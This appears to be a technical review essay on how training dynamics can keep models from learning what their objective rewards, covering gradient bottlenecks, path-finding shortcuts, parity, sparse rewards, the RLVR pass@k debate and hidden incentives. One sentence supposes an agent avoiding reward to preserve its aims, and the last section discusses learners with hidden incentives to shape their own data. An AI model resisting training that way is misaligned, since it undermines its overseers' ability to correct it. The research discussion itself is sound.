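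The last layer turns a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, into V scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than D. In the main experiment, for example, V was 49,152 and D was at most 4,096. The logits are z = Wh, where W is a matrix with V rows and D columns, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p. If y is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the gradient of the loss is

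∂L/∂z = p − y and ∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

The first gradient has V entries, and the second has only D. All the layers below the last one learn from the second. Any part of p − y that is perpendicular to every column of W contributes nothing to the second gradient.

Godey and Artzi measured this lost part in five families of models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that its norm, or length, was 95–99% of the full gradient's. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The surviving part therefore has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the gradient's norm when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%.

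We would expect a loss of about this size even if W pointed in random directions. A random projection from V to D dimensions keeps D/V of the squared norm on average. With D = 4,096 and V = 49,152, that is one twelfth, so the discarded part has about 96% of the original norm. A better choice of directions could keep much more. In one model with a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 directions would capture 70% of the gradient, but trained output layers do not preferentially align with them.

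This percentage doesn't prove that training will fail, because the surviving gradient is still the exact gradient for the hidden state, and the lost part describes changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce. Godey and Artzi argue that training becomes inefficient. If we put the logits for every context in one table, a small gradient step can change the table only by a matrix of rank 2D or less, while the change that would reduce the loss fastest has a rank close to V. When they moved the logits the same distance along the compressed direction and along the direction of the full gradient, the compressed direction reduced the loss far less.

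Godey and Artzi tested the effect on learning with an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated, so a model only has to copy the previous symbol. To show that a transformer can represent the solution, they place the symbols' output vectors at different points on a circle and point the hidden state at the correct one. As the hidden state gets longer, the probability of the correct symbol approaches 1. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any vocabulary, although with 131,072 evenly spaced symbols the hidden state would need a length of around 10 billion to separate neighbours clearly.

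Their transformer had 576 dimensions, which leaves far more room between symbols, and 106 million parameters, not counting its token vectors. They trained it on 41 million tokens with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, it learned to copy at most learning rates. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. It would repeat a symbol a few times and then switch to another.

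The approximation error here is essentially zero, so the failure comes from training. Gradient compression may not explain all of it, because the total amount of data was the same for every vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary therefore also meant less data per symbol. Each symbol filled about 625 training sequences when there were 1,024 symbols, but only about five when there were 131,072.

Godey and Artzi also trained eight language models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All eight had the same main network, but the width of the bottleneck in their output layers ranged from 32 to 4,096. The widest model matched the final loss of the narrowest after only 700 million tokens, converging about 16 times faster. It averaged 50.8% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 42.0% for the narrowest. A width of 1,024 already gave 50.4%, so most of the difference arose below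 that width.

These runs don't separate the two kinds of error as cleanly as SpamLang does. Natural text often has many plausible next tokens, and a narrow output layer can't represent every possible set of probabilities for them. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore be approximation error.

There is no easy remedy yet. Godey and Artzi tried making the columns of W closer to perpendicular, penalizing the misalignment directly, and sending the error back through a different matrix. All three changes slowed training. Some earlier output layers can represent more distributions, but their gradients still have to pass through D dimensions.

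### The path-finding shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-finding task to test whether a model that learns to predict one token at a time can learn to plan. The task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length extend from a start node. The model receives the graph's edges in shuffled order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must then write the path from start to goal.

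Suppose the arms are 12→40→7→31 and 12→5→66→18, and the goal is 18. The correct answer is 12, 5, 66, 18. Someone working forwards has to follow both arms to find out which one leads to 18. Working backwards is easier because only one edge leads into each node, so 18 must come from 66, 66 from 5, and 5 from 12.

Language models are usually trained by teacher forcing, where they predict each token of an answer given all the correct earlier tokens. When the model has to predict 66, its input already includes 5, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every step except the first, where the model must choose between 5 and 40.

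The training objective still favours planning. With d arms, a model that guesses the first step has an expected loss of at least log d on that step, while a model that plans can reduce it to zero. But once the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer produce errors that could teach it to trace the path backwards. This resembles gradient starvation, in which learning an easy feature removes the errors needed to learn a harder one.

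The model then has to learn the whole backward search from the first token alone. If the search takes four steps with ten candidate operations each, there are 10,000 combinations, and only the correct one reliably predicts the first token. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps if one wrong operation makes the answer useless and the learner gets no other guidance.

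They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, as they would by guessing the first step. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked learning token by token. Accuracy on the first step after the start improved on the training graphs because of overfitting, but stayed at chance on new ones. The models therefore reached a high training score on a fixed set of graphs, but the objective-level argument fails for the wider distribution those graphs came from.

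Bachmann and Nagarajan found two changes that helped. Models learned the task easily when they wrote the path in reverse, starting from the goal. The second change was to replace the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones during training, which made the shortcut impossible. Models often failed to fit the training data under this change, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. They learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if they were working backwards.

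Other researchers have since found many ways to make the task learnable. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the failure to excess supervision and gives several solutions that work with standard decoder-only transformers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results from 200,000 examples with an objective that also trains the network to predict its next internal state.

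Perhaps the smallest change is to make the model predict one extra token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. When the model also had to predict the token after next, it reached 100% with 500,000 examples. At test time the model used only its ordinary next-token output, so the same kind of network can represent the solution and run it one token at a time.

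They explain the improvement with a simplified two-layer transformer and three-node paths, in which the start node is followed by a token for the middle node and then one for the goal. Predicting the goal is easy because it appears in the prompt, and this extra task trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node with an edge leading to it. With ordinary training, both layers have to learn from the same error signal, and neither gets useful guidance until the other works.

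Huang and colleagues also tried a tree that branches at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. Ordinary training then improved with more data, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. Multi-token training still did better in most cases, so removing the shortcut can't be its only benefit. However, in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while an objective based on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy.

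Another approach is to drop the left-to-right order. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in missing tokens in any order, so they can start near the goal. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that such models came close to perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, while the left-to-right baseline did no better than chance on the first step. However, their training was unstable and varied between random seeds, because only some of the orders they trained on gave a useful signal.

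*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a surprising success with next-token training. The model memorized the edges of one large, fixed graph during training instead of reading a new graph in every prompt. It also practised finding paths to 75% of the goals, and then had to find paths to the rest. It succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, even when it was trained only on the first step of each path, which should have been the hardest part.

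The vectors that represent the nodes seem to explain this result. As the model memorized individual edges, the vectors for nodes on the same arm became similar. The model could then choose the first step by picking the neighbour of the start node whose vector was closest to the goal's, without tracing the path. The exponential search in Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument is therefore not inherent to the task, because a network may find a representation that avoids it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues still don't know why training produces this arrangement rather than a simple lookup table, which fits the edges equally well and is quicker to learn. Their models still fail when the graph is in the prompt.

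### Parity and initial alignment

In both multiplication and path-finding, partial solutions earn little credit. Parity is the extreme case. If every input is +1 or −1, the parity of n inputs is their product:

f(x) = x₁·x₂·…·xₙ

Changing any one input changes the answer. If we know all the inputs but one, we can still only guess the answer. More generally, any function that ignores one of the n inputs has exactly zero correlation with f when the inputs are random.

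A small network can represent parity because the answer depends only on the sum of the inputs. For two inputs, each 1 or −1, with sum s, the formula max(0, s) + max(0, −s) − 1 gives 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. For n inputs, the sum has n + 1 possible values, so roughly n ReLU neurons can form a zigzag function of the sum that gives the right answer at each value.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, proved that gradient descent can't learn certain targets efficiently if the untrained network has almost no correlation with them. They define the initial alignment between a target f and a network as

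INAL = max over neurons v of E_θ[(E_x[f(x)·v_θ(x)])²]

where v_θ(x) is the output of neuron v. The inner average is the neuron's correlation with the target over random inputs x, and the outer average is over the random initial weights θ. An alignment is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows.

The theorem applies to a version of the task with extra, irrelevant inputs. If the target depends on n inputs, the network receives n^(1+ε), where ε is any positive number. If the alignment is negligible for a standard activation such as the ReLU, no fully connected network of polynomial size can do noticeably better than chance on the enlarged task after a polynomial number of training steps. The result requires random and independent inputs, initial weights drawn independently from one distribution, and training by noisy gradient descent, which adds a little random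 error to each gradient.

The proof relies on the network treating all its inputs alike before training. If it could learn the target, it could therefore learn any version of the target with the inputs rearranged. Suppose the target is the parity of 20 of the 90 inputs. There are about 5 × 10¹⁹ sets of 20, and the parities of any two different sets are uncorrelated. The gradient then contains too little information about which set is correct to be distinguished from noise.

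This argument doesn't cover the parity of all the inputs, because reordering them doesn't change the target. In 2022 the researchers conjectured that small initial alignment would prevent learning there too. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the outcome depends on the distribution of the initial weights. With Gaussian weights, noisy gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps, at least for the loss function they analyse. If every initial weight in the first layer is +1 or −1, a large enough network can learn the parity perfectly in one step that changes only the output weights.

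The reason is that weights of ±1 already compute most of the answer. Let m be the number of positions where a neuron's weights w and the input x have opposite signs. Then

w·x = n − 2m and x₁·…·xₙ = (w₁·…·wₙ)·(−1)^m

The vectors w = (1, −1, 1, 1) and x = (1, 1, −1, 1) differ in m = 2 positions, so w·x = 4 − 2m = 0. The product of the weights times (−1)^m is −1 × 1 = −1, which is the correct parity. In general, each neuron's input w·x determines m, and m determines the parity up to a sign that is fixed for that neuron, so training only has to combine the neurons. With Gaussian weights, w·x doesn't determine m in this way. The method tolerates small deviations from ±1, proportional to 1/n.

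Some learning methods can learn parity efficiently. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve a system of linear equations, can quickly identify the relevant inputs from noiseless examples. Gradient descent can also learn the parity of a small, fixed number of inputs, but the number of examples it needs grows roughly as d^(k−1) for k relevant inputs out of d. With d = 100, that is about 10,000 examples for k = 3 and 10¹⁸ for k = 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

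Intermediate steps remove most of this difficulty. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studies a one-layer transformer that writes down the parities of pairs of inputs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. Each parity involves only two inputs, few enough for the gradient to identify them. Under the paper's assumptions about the data and the accuracy of the gradients, each training step solves one more level of the calculation. Eight relevant inputs require three levels, so three training steps are enough.

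## When reinforcement learning rarely samples the better behaviour

In supervised training, we can show a network the right answer even if the network would almost never produce it. With on-policy exploration, an agent learns only from behaviour that its current policy produces. It may therefore not learn a better behaviour in any practical amount of time, even if it can represent that behaviour and the score rises all the way towards it. The slope here is almost flat, though it leads towards the better behaviour rather than away from it as in the two-state problem.

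### A wait of about 1/p

Suppose an agent chooses between two behaviours. The better one earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and the agent chooses the better one with probability p. The expected reward is J = p. If the parameter is the log-odds, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), then

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)

This slope is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only about one millionth when p is one in a million. Gradient ascent in very small steps needs a time of

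t = (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2·ln((1 − p)/p)

to raise the probability from p to 1/2. When p is small, the first term dominates and the wait is roughly 1/p. It is 108 units of time from a start of 1% and about a million units from a start of one in a million.

The learning curve looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump. An agent that starts out sampling the better behaviour one time in a million spends half the total time reaching two in a million, and only the last 108 units of time going from 1% to 50%. The arithmetic is the same whether the better behaviour is rare by accident or because the agent avoids a reward to preserve its aims.

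The calculation also uses the exact gradient, but in practice the agent has to estimate it from samples. If p is one in a million, the chance that 64,000 samples contain at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^64,000, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing about the better behaviour.

GRPO, a policy gradient method widely used for language models, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division magnifies the effect of a rare success, but if every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update.

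### Vanishing gradients when rewards hardly vary

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2024), Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Let V(x; θ) be the expected reward for an input x, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the answers that the model currently gives to x. Then, for rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6·L·γ·σ^(2/3)

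where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the network's logits. The gradient for an input therefore vanishes if the model's answers nearly all earn the same reward, even if that reward is very low.

Each answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability and to the difference between its reward and the average. Likely answers contribute little because their rewards are close to the average, and a much better answer contributes little because it is unlikely. In the example with two behaviours, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.001 when p is one in a million, so σ^(2/3) is 0.01. The true slope is 10,000 times smaller, so the bound can be very loose.

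Supervised training doesn't have this problem. If we train on examples of the better behaviour, the objective is ln p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. Raising p from one in a million to 50% then takes 14.8 units of time instead of a million. Both objectives have the same best solution, so the difference can't come from which behaviour scores best.

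Razin and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many inputs were low on average and barely varied. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their answers were about equally bad. On two of these datasets, the initial standard deviation of an input's reward correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward (0.48 and 0.46). With supervised training, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

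Learning could still be extremely slow in further experiments that removed the problem of insufficient exploration. Raising the learning rate or making the outputs more random did not adequately fix this. The Adam optimizer rescales the gradient for a whole batch, but inputs with almost no variation still contribute very little compared with the others. A short phase of supervised training worked best. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them.

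Those models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But later work has found the same obstacle in other settings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up on reward models, networks that grade a language model's answers. If a reward model gives similar grades to most of the answers, the objective is nearly flat, and training is slow even if the grades rank the answers correctly.

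Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, in which the starting model never succeeds. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, they tested methods that reward partial progress, encourage diverse answers or assign credit to individual steps, but none of them got training started. When they added easier graphs to the training data, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the original hard task. The easier graphs presumably gave it some successes to build on.

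### How exploration bonuses change training

Engineers often add a bonus to the reward when the agent tries unusual actions or visits unfamiliar situations. The total objective is L(θ) = J(θ) + J_int(θ), where J is the expected reward for the task and J_int is the weighted bonus. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) separates two effects of such a bonus. The bonus changes the shape of the objective and the gradient estimates the agent gets from its samples.

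They illustrate the first effect with a car in a valley that has two floors separated by a hill. The car starts on the higher floor and earns more on the lower one. Its policy has two parameters, which set how strongly it steers towards the lower floor and how much random noise it adds. Without a bonus, the objective has a global maximum with a return of 71.8 and a local maximum with a return of 62.2. The table shows how this changes with a bonus for visiting a wide range of positions and with one for choosing varied actions. All returns exclude the bonuses.

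| Bonus | Weight | Return at the global maximum of L | Return at the other local maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Varied positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Varied positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | no other maximum |
| Varied positions | 1 | 68.6 | no other maximum |
| Varied actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Varied actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Varied actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | no other maximum |

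At a weight of 0.1, the bonus for varied positions removes the local optimum with almost no loss in task performance. The bonus for varied actions removes it only at a weight so large that the best policy for the combined objective is hardly better at the task than the policy at the local optimum was. Bolland and colleagues point out that there is no universal solution. A bonus that is certain to preserve the best policy in every environment also leaves the shape of the objective unchanged, so it can't remove local optima.

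The second effect can matter even when the objective has no bad optima. In another example, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 15 tiles and earns a reward of 100 for reaching the right end. It tries to go right with probability θ and left otherwise, and each attempt to move fails 70% of the time. The expected reward has a single peak, at θ = 1. But the agent estimates the gradient from eight episodes of 100 steps, and the estimate is exactly zero if no episode reaches the target. At θ = 0.2, the chance that at least one of the eight reaches it is less than three in a million. The agent then appears to be at a stationary point, although the true gradient points towards the optimum.

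With a bonus, every episode provides some signal. In this example, both kinds of bonus leave the best policy at θ = 1 and make updates more likely to go in the right direction. But if the agent seldom reaches the target, training may settle on the policy that earns the largest bonus, which is θ = 0.5 for the bonus on varied actions.

If a system was trained with a bonus, an objective-level argument about it therefore has to use the combined objective. Another way to encourage exploration is to let the agent try several times and score the best attempt. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports that this kind of objective kept an agent's actions more varied, and gave better performance, than a standard bonus did.

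### Stalling on a mediocre answer

A rare behaviour becomes even harder to learn if a more common one is fairly good. Shang and colleagues study a policy in which every answer y has its own logit. Under gradient ascent, the logit changes at a rate of

π(y)·(r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. An answer can therefore gain faster than a better one if it is much more likely.

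In their example, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and all other answers earn −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best answer a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one 0.1, with the rest spread evenly over 100 bad answers. The average reward is about −0.82. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, and the mediocre answer's at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16, about 89 times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the mediocre answer's faster rise makes the best answer less likely at first, even though the best answer's reward is far above average.

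Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 better than average and extremely rare, so the policy almost stops improving. If the mediocre answer's reward were −1 instead, the best answer would be the only one that beats the average, and its probability would rise from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding a mediocre answer can delay learning the best one by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. If p is the best answer's initial probability, the time to reach it grows at least in proportion to p^(−14/13) if the mediocre answer is rewarded, and at most in proportion to 1/p if it isn't. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that don't share parameters. If answers share parameters, learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may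 not interfere, but learning one that differs from it in certain ways can keep the policy from ever reaching it.

The analysis implies that errors in a reward function can have quite different effects. If a bad answer gets the top reward, training will tend towards that answer. If a bad answer gets a moderately high reward, the policy may stall on it. But an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect, and giving a mediocre answer too low a reward can speed up learning. In the example, the same answer is best before and after we change the reward, so an objective-level argument leads to the same prediction in both cases. In one of them, that prediction may remain wrong for any practical length of training.

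Shang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and a stricter one gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. Partial credit is most useful when the model never satisfies both constraints, because the stricter reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

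### The dispute over new abilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of a language model's answers, for example by running tests on its code, and rewards the correct ones. This training greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it enables models to solve new kinds of problem or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. We would expect the second outcome, often called sharpening, if a model can learn only from successes it already samples.

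The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. When Yue and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference, it was a runner-up for the best paper award. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

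pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could also solve nearly everything that a trained model could.

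Yue and colleagues contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation raised the whole pass@k curve. This is consistent with the calculation for the two behaviours, since a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never sample.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why the curves cross. In its model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies that many problems share. After training for time τ, a strategy that started with probability w₀ and solves a fraction f of all problems has probability proportional to w₀·e^(τf).

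For example, suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 20%, and neither works on the other's problems. The starting model uses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After training for τ = 5, it uses B with probability 0.03. Its pass@1 has risen from 0.56 to 0.78, but its pass@10 has fallen from 0.999 to 0.86 because it now rarely uses B, the only strategy that solves the other 20% of the problems.

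Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average, the starting model must have a higher pass@k than the trained model at large k. Neither result holds in general. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve performance on all of them at once. Liu's analysis also fixes the set of strategies in advance, so it can't represent a model learning a new one. It explains how sharpening can narrow a model's range, but it can't establish that training never extends that range.

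### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k at a large k measures whether a model finds a solution with a realistic amount of sampling. It can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so any model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. A "new ability" therefore has to mean something like a success rate that rises from too low to notice to high enough to use, and whether a model has gained one can depend on the k we choose.

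Another difficulty is that a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school-level questions, the starting model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem.

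Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. He split each gain in pass@1 into finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model could not. For example, a model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right scores 42%. If training raises the two figures to 90% and 72%, the score rises to 64.8%, almost entirely because the model finishes more answers.

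Under tight limits, finishing attempts accounted for 82% of the change. When the model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from greater reliability. Solving new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang counted a problem as new if the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. This test can overcount new problems, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail eight times in a row in 92% of cases. Only about five of the 144 physics problems that seemed new still counted as new after he sampled more answers or read them.

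Sharpening, however, can mean that a model comes to favour answers that were already likely, or answers that were correct but unlikely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first meaning on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised a model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from the starting model in a way that favours its more likely answers gave no improvement over taking its most probable token at each step.

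The starting model then wrote the answers, but with the trained model's preferred token substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The starting model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning, but it seldom made certain choices that led to a correct answer. With the token substitutions, it also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so it kept some of the range that training had removed.

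### Evidence that training can go further

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to Yue and colleagues in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for it, so that the model could not have seen solutions before. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts at one family of puzzles (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. After training, it solved all 100 problems.

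When the model earned a reward only for passing every test, it did not improve. When it earned a reward for the fraction of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. This resembles the stalling that Shang and colleagues describe. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. We would expect a plateau of this shape if the time to learn a behaviour is roughly 1/p.

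The newest evidence on the same side comes from models that translate descriptions of programs into formal specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) takes a model with 27 billion parameters that has already had supervised training, and compares it before and after reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts per problem, the final model solved 96.3% of 300 problems and the earlier one solved 85.7%. The final model solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and missed only one that the earlier one solved. The earlier model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the final one did with eight. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but the final model had little room left to improve.

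Some researchers expect larger gains for agents that use tools over many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 problems and the starting model solved 77. Training gained five problems and lost one. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports a bigger difference for a search agent, whose best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model would catch up with more, as starting models did in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons.

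Changing the objective can also raise the limit. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trains models with an objective closer to the ln p of supervised training, which gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. The resulting model solved three AIME problems that neither the starting model nor a GRPO-trained version of it could solve. Both of those models gave its correct solutions very low probability. By contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that the solutions ordinary RLVR produced for two AIME problems were ones the starting model was already likely to write.

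These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how close the starting model is to succeeding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training sharpens abilities where the model already succeeds and may produce new ones near the edge of its competence. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short training run fixed 29 school-level mathematics problems, all of which the starting model could already solve within 64 attempts. Sun and colleagues' puzzles were out of reach at first, but partial credit brought the model close enough to solving them for the strict reward to work.

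A model may also reach a new behaviour by combining skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. The models then solved problems with more numbers, using expressions whose structure had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. On problems made by joining three, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

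Training on separate skills often does not teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on individual operations did not learn to chain them, while models trained on chains also learned the individual operations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from the reinforcement learning data, and the model did not recover them from the remaining problems. Putting the missing skills back individually helped little with longer combinations, but putting back problems that combined them restored much of the lost performance.

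## When the training update leaves out part of the objective

In the examples so far, gradient updates pointed toward a higher score, even if the slope was almost flat or led to a poor local optimum. This is the first premise of the objective-level argument, and it can fail when a system's behaviour changes the data it receives later. If the update ignores that effect, training can steadily lower the score it is supposed to raise.

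A recommender that predicts which articles a news site's readers will click can become more accurate by modelling their tastes better, but also by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases like this, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. The change isn't always harmful. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

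They distinguish three senses in which a learner can have an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

In an objective-level argument, one infers from an incentive's presence that a learner will pursue it. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck. If the incentive is hidden, more capacity and training won't help.

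### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues test for hidden incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Each defection raises the reward by 1/2 at the current step but lowers it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

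Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p at every step. Its average reward is

J(p) = p − p/2 − 1/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated at the previous step, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The slope is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the full gradient leads to always cooperating.

If the update counts only the immediate reward (a discount factor of zero), it treats the previous action as fixed, so the first term contributes nothing and the slope is −1/2. The update is as large as the true gradient but points the other way, so training moves to defection and stays there.

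Cooperating slightly more often would raise the average reward, so always defecting isn't a local optimum. The agent can try both actions often and still learn to defect, so poor exploration isn't the cause either. To change the result, we have to change which rewards the update counts. If it includes future rewards with a discount factor of γ, cooperating now changes the discounted total by −1/2 + γ, so the agent learns to cooperate if γ is greater than 1/2.

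In this test, the researchers want the agent to defect. An agent that ignores the future has no incentive to change its own future data, so cooperation suggests that training has revealed an incentive the researchers meant to hide. Agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero almost always passed.

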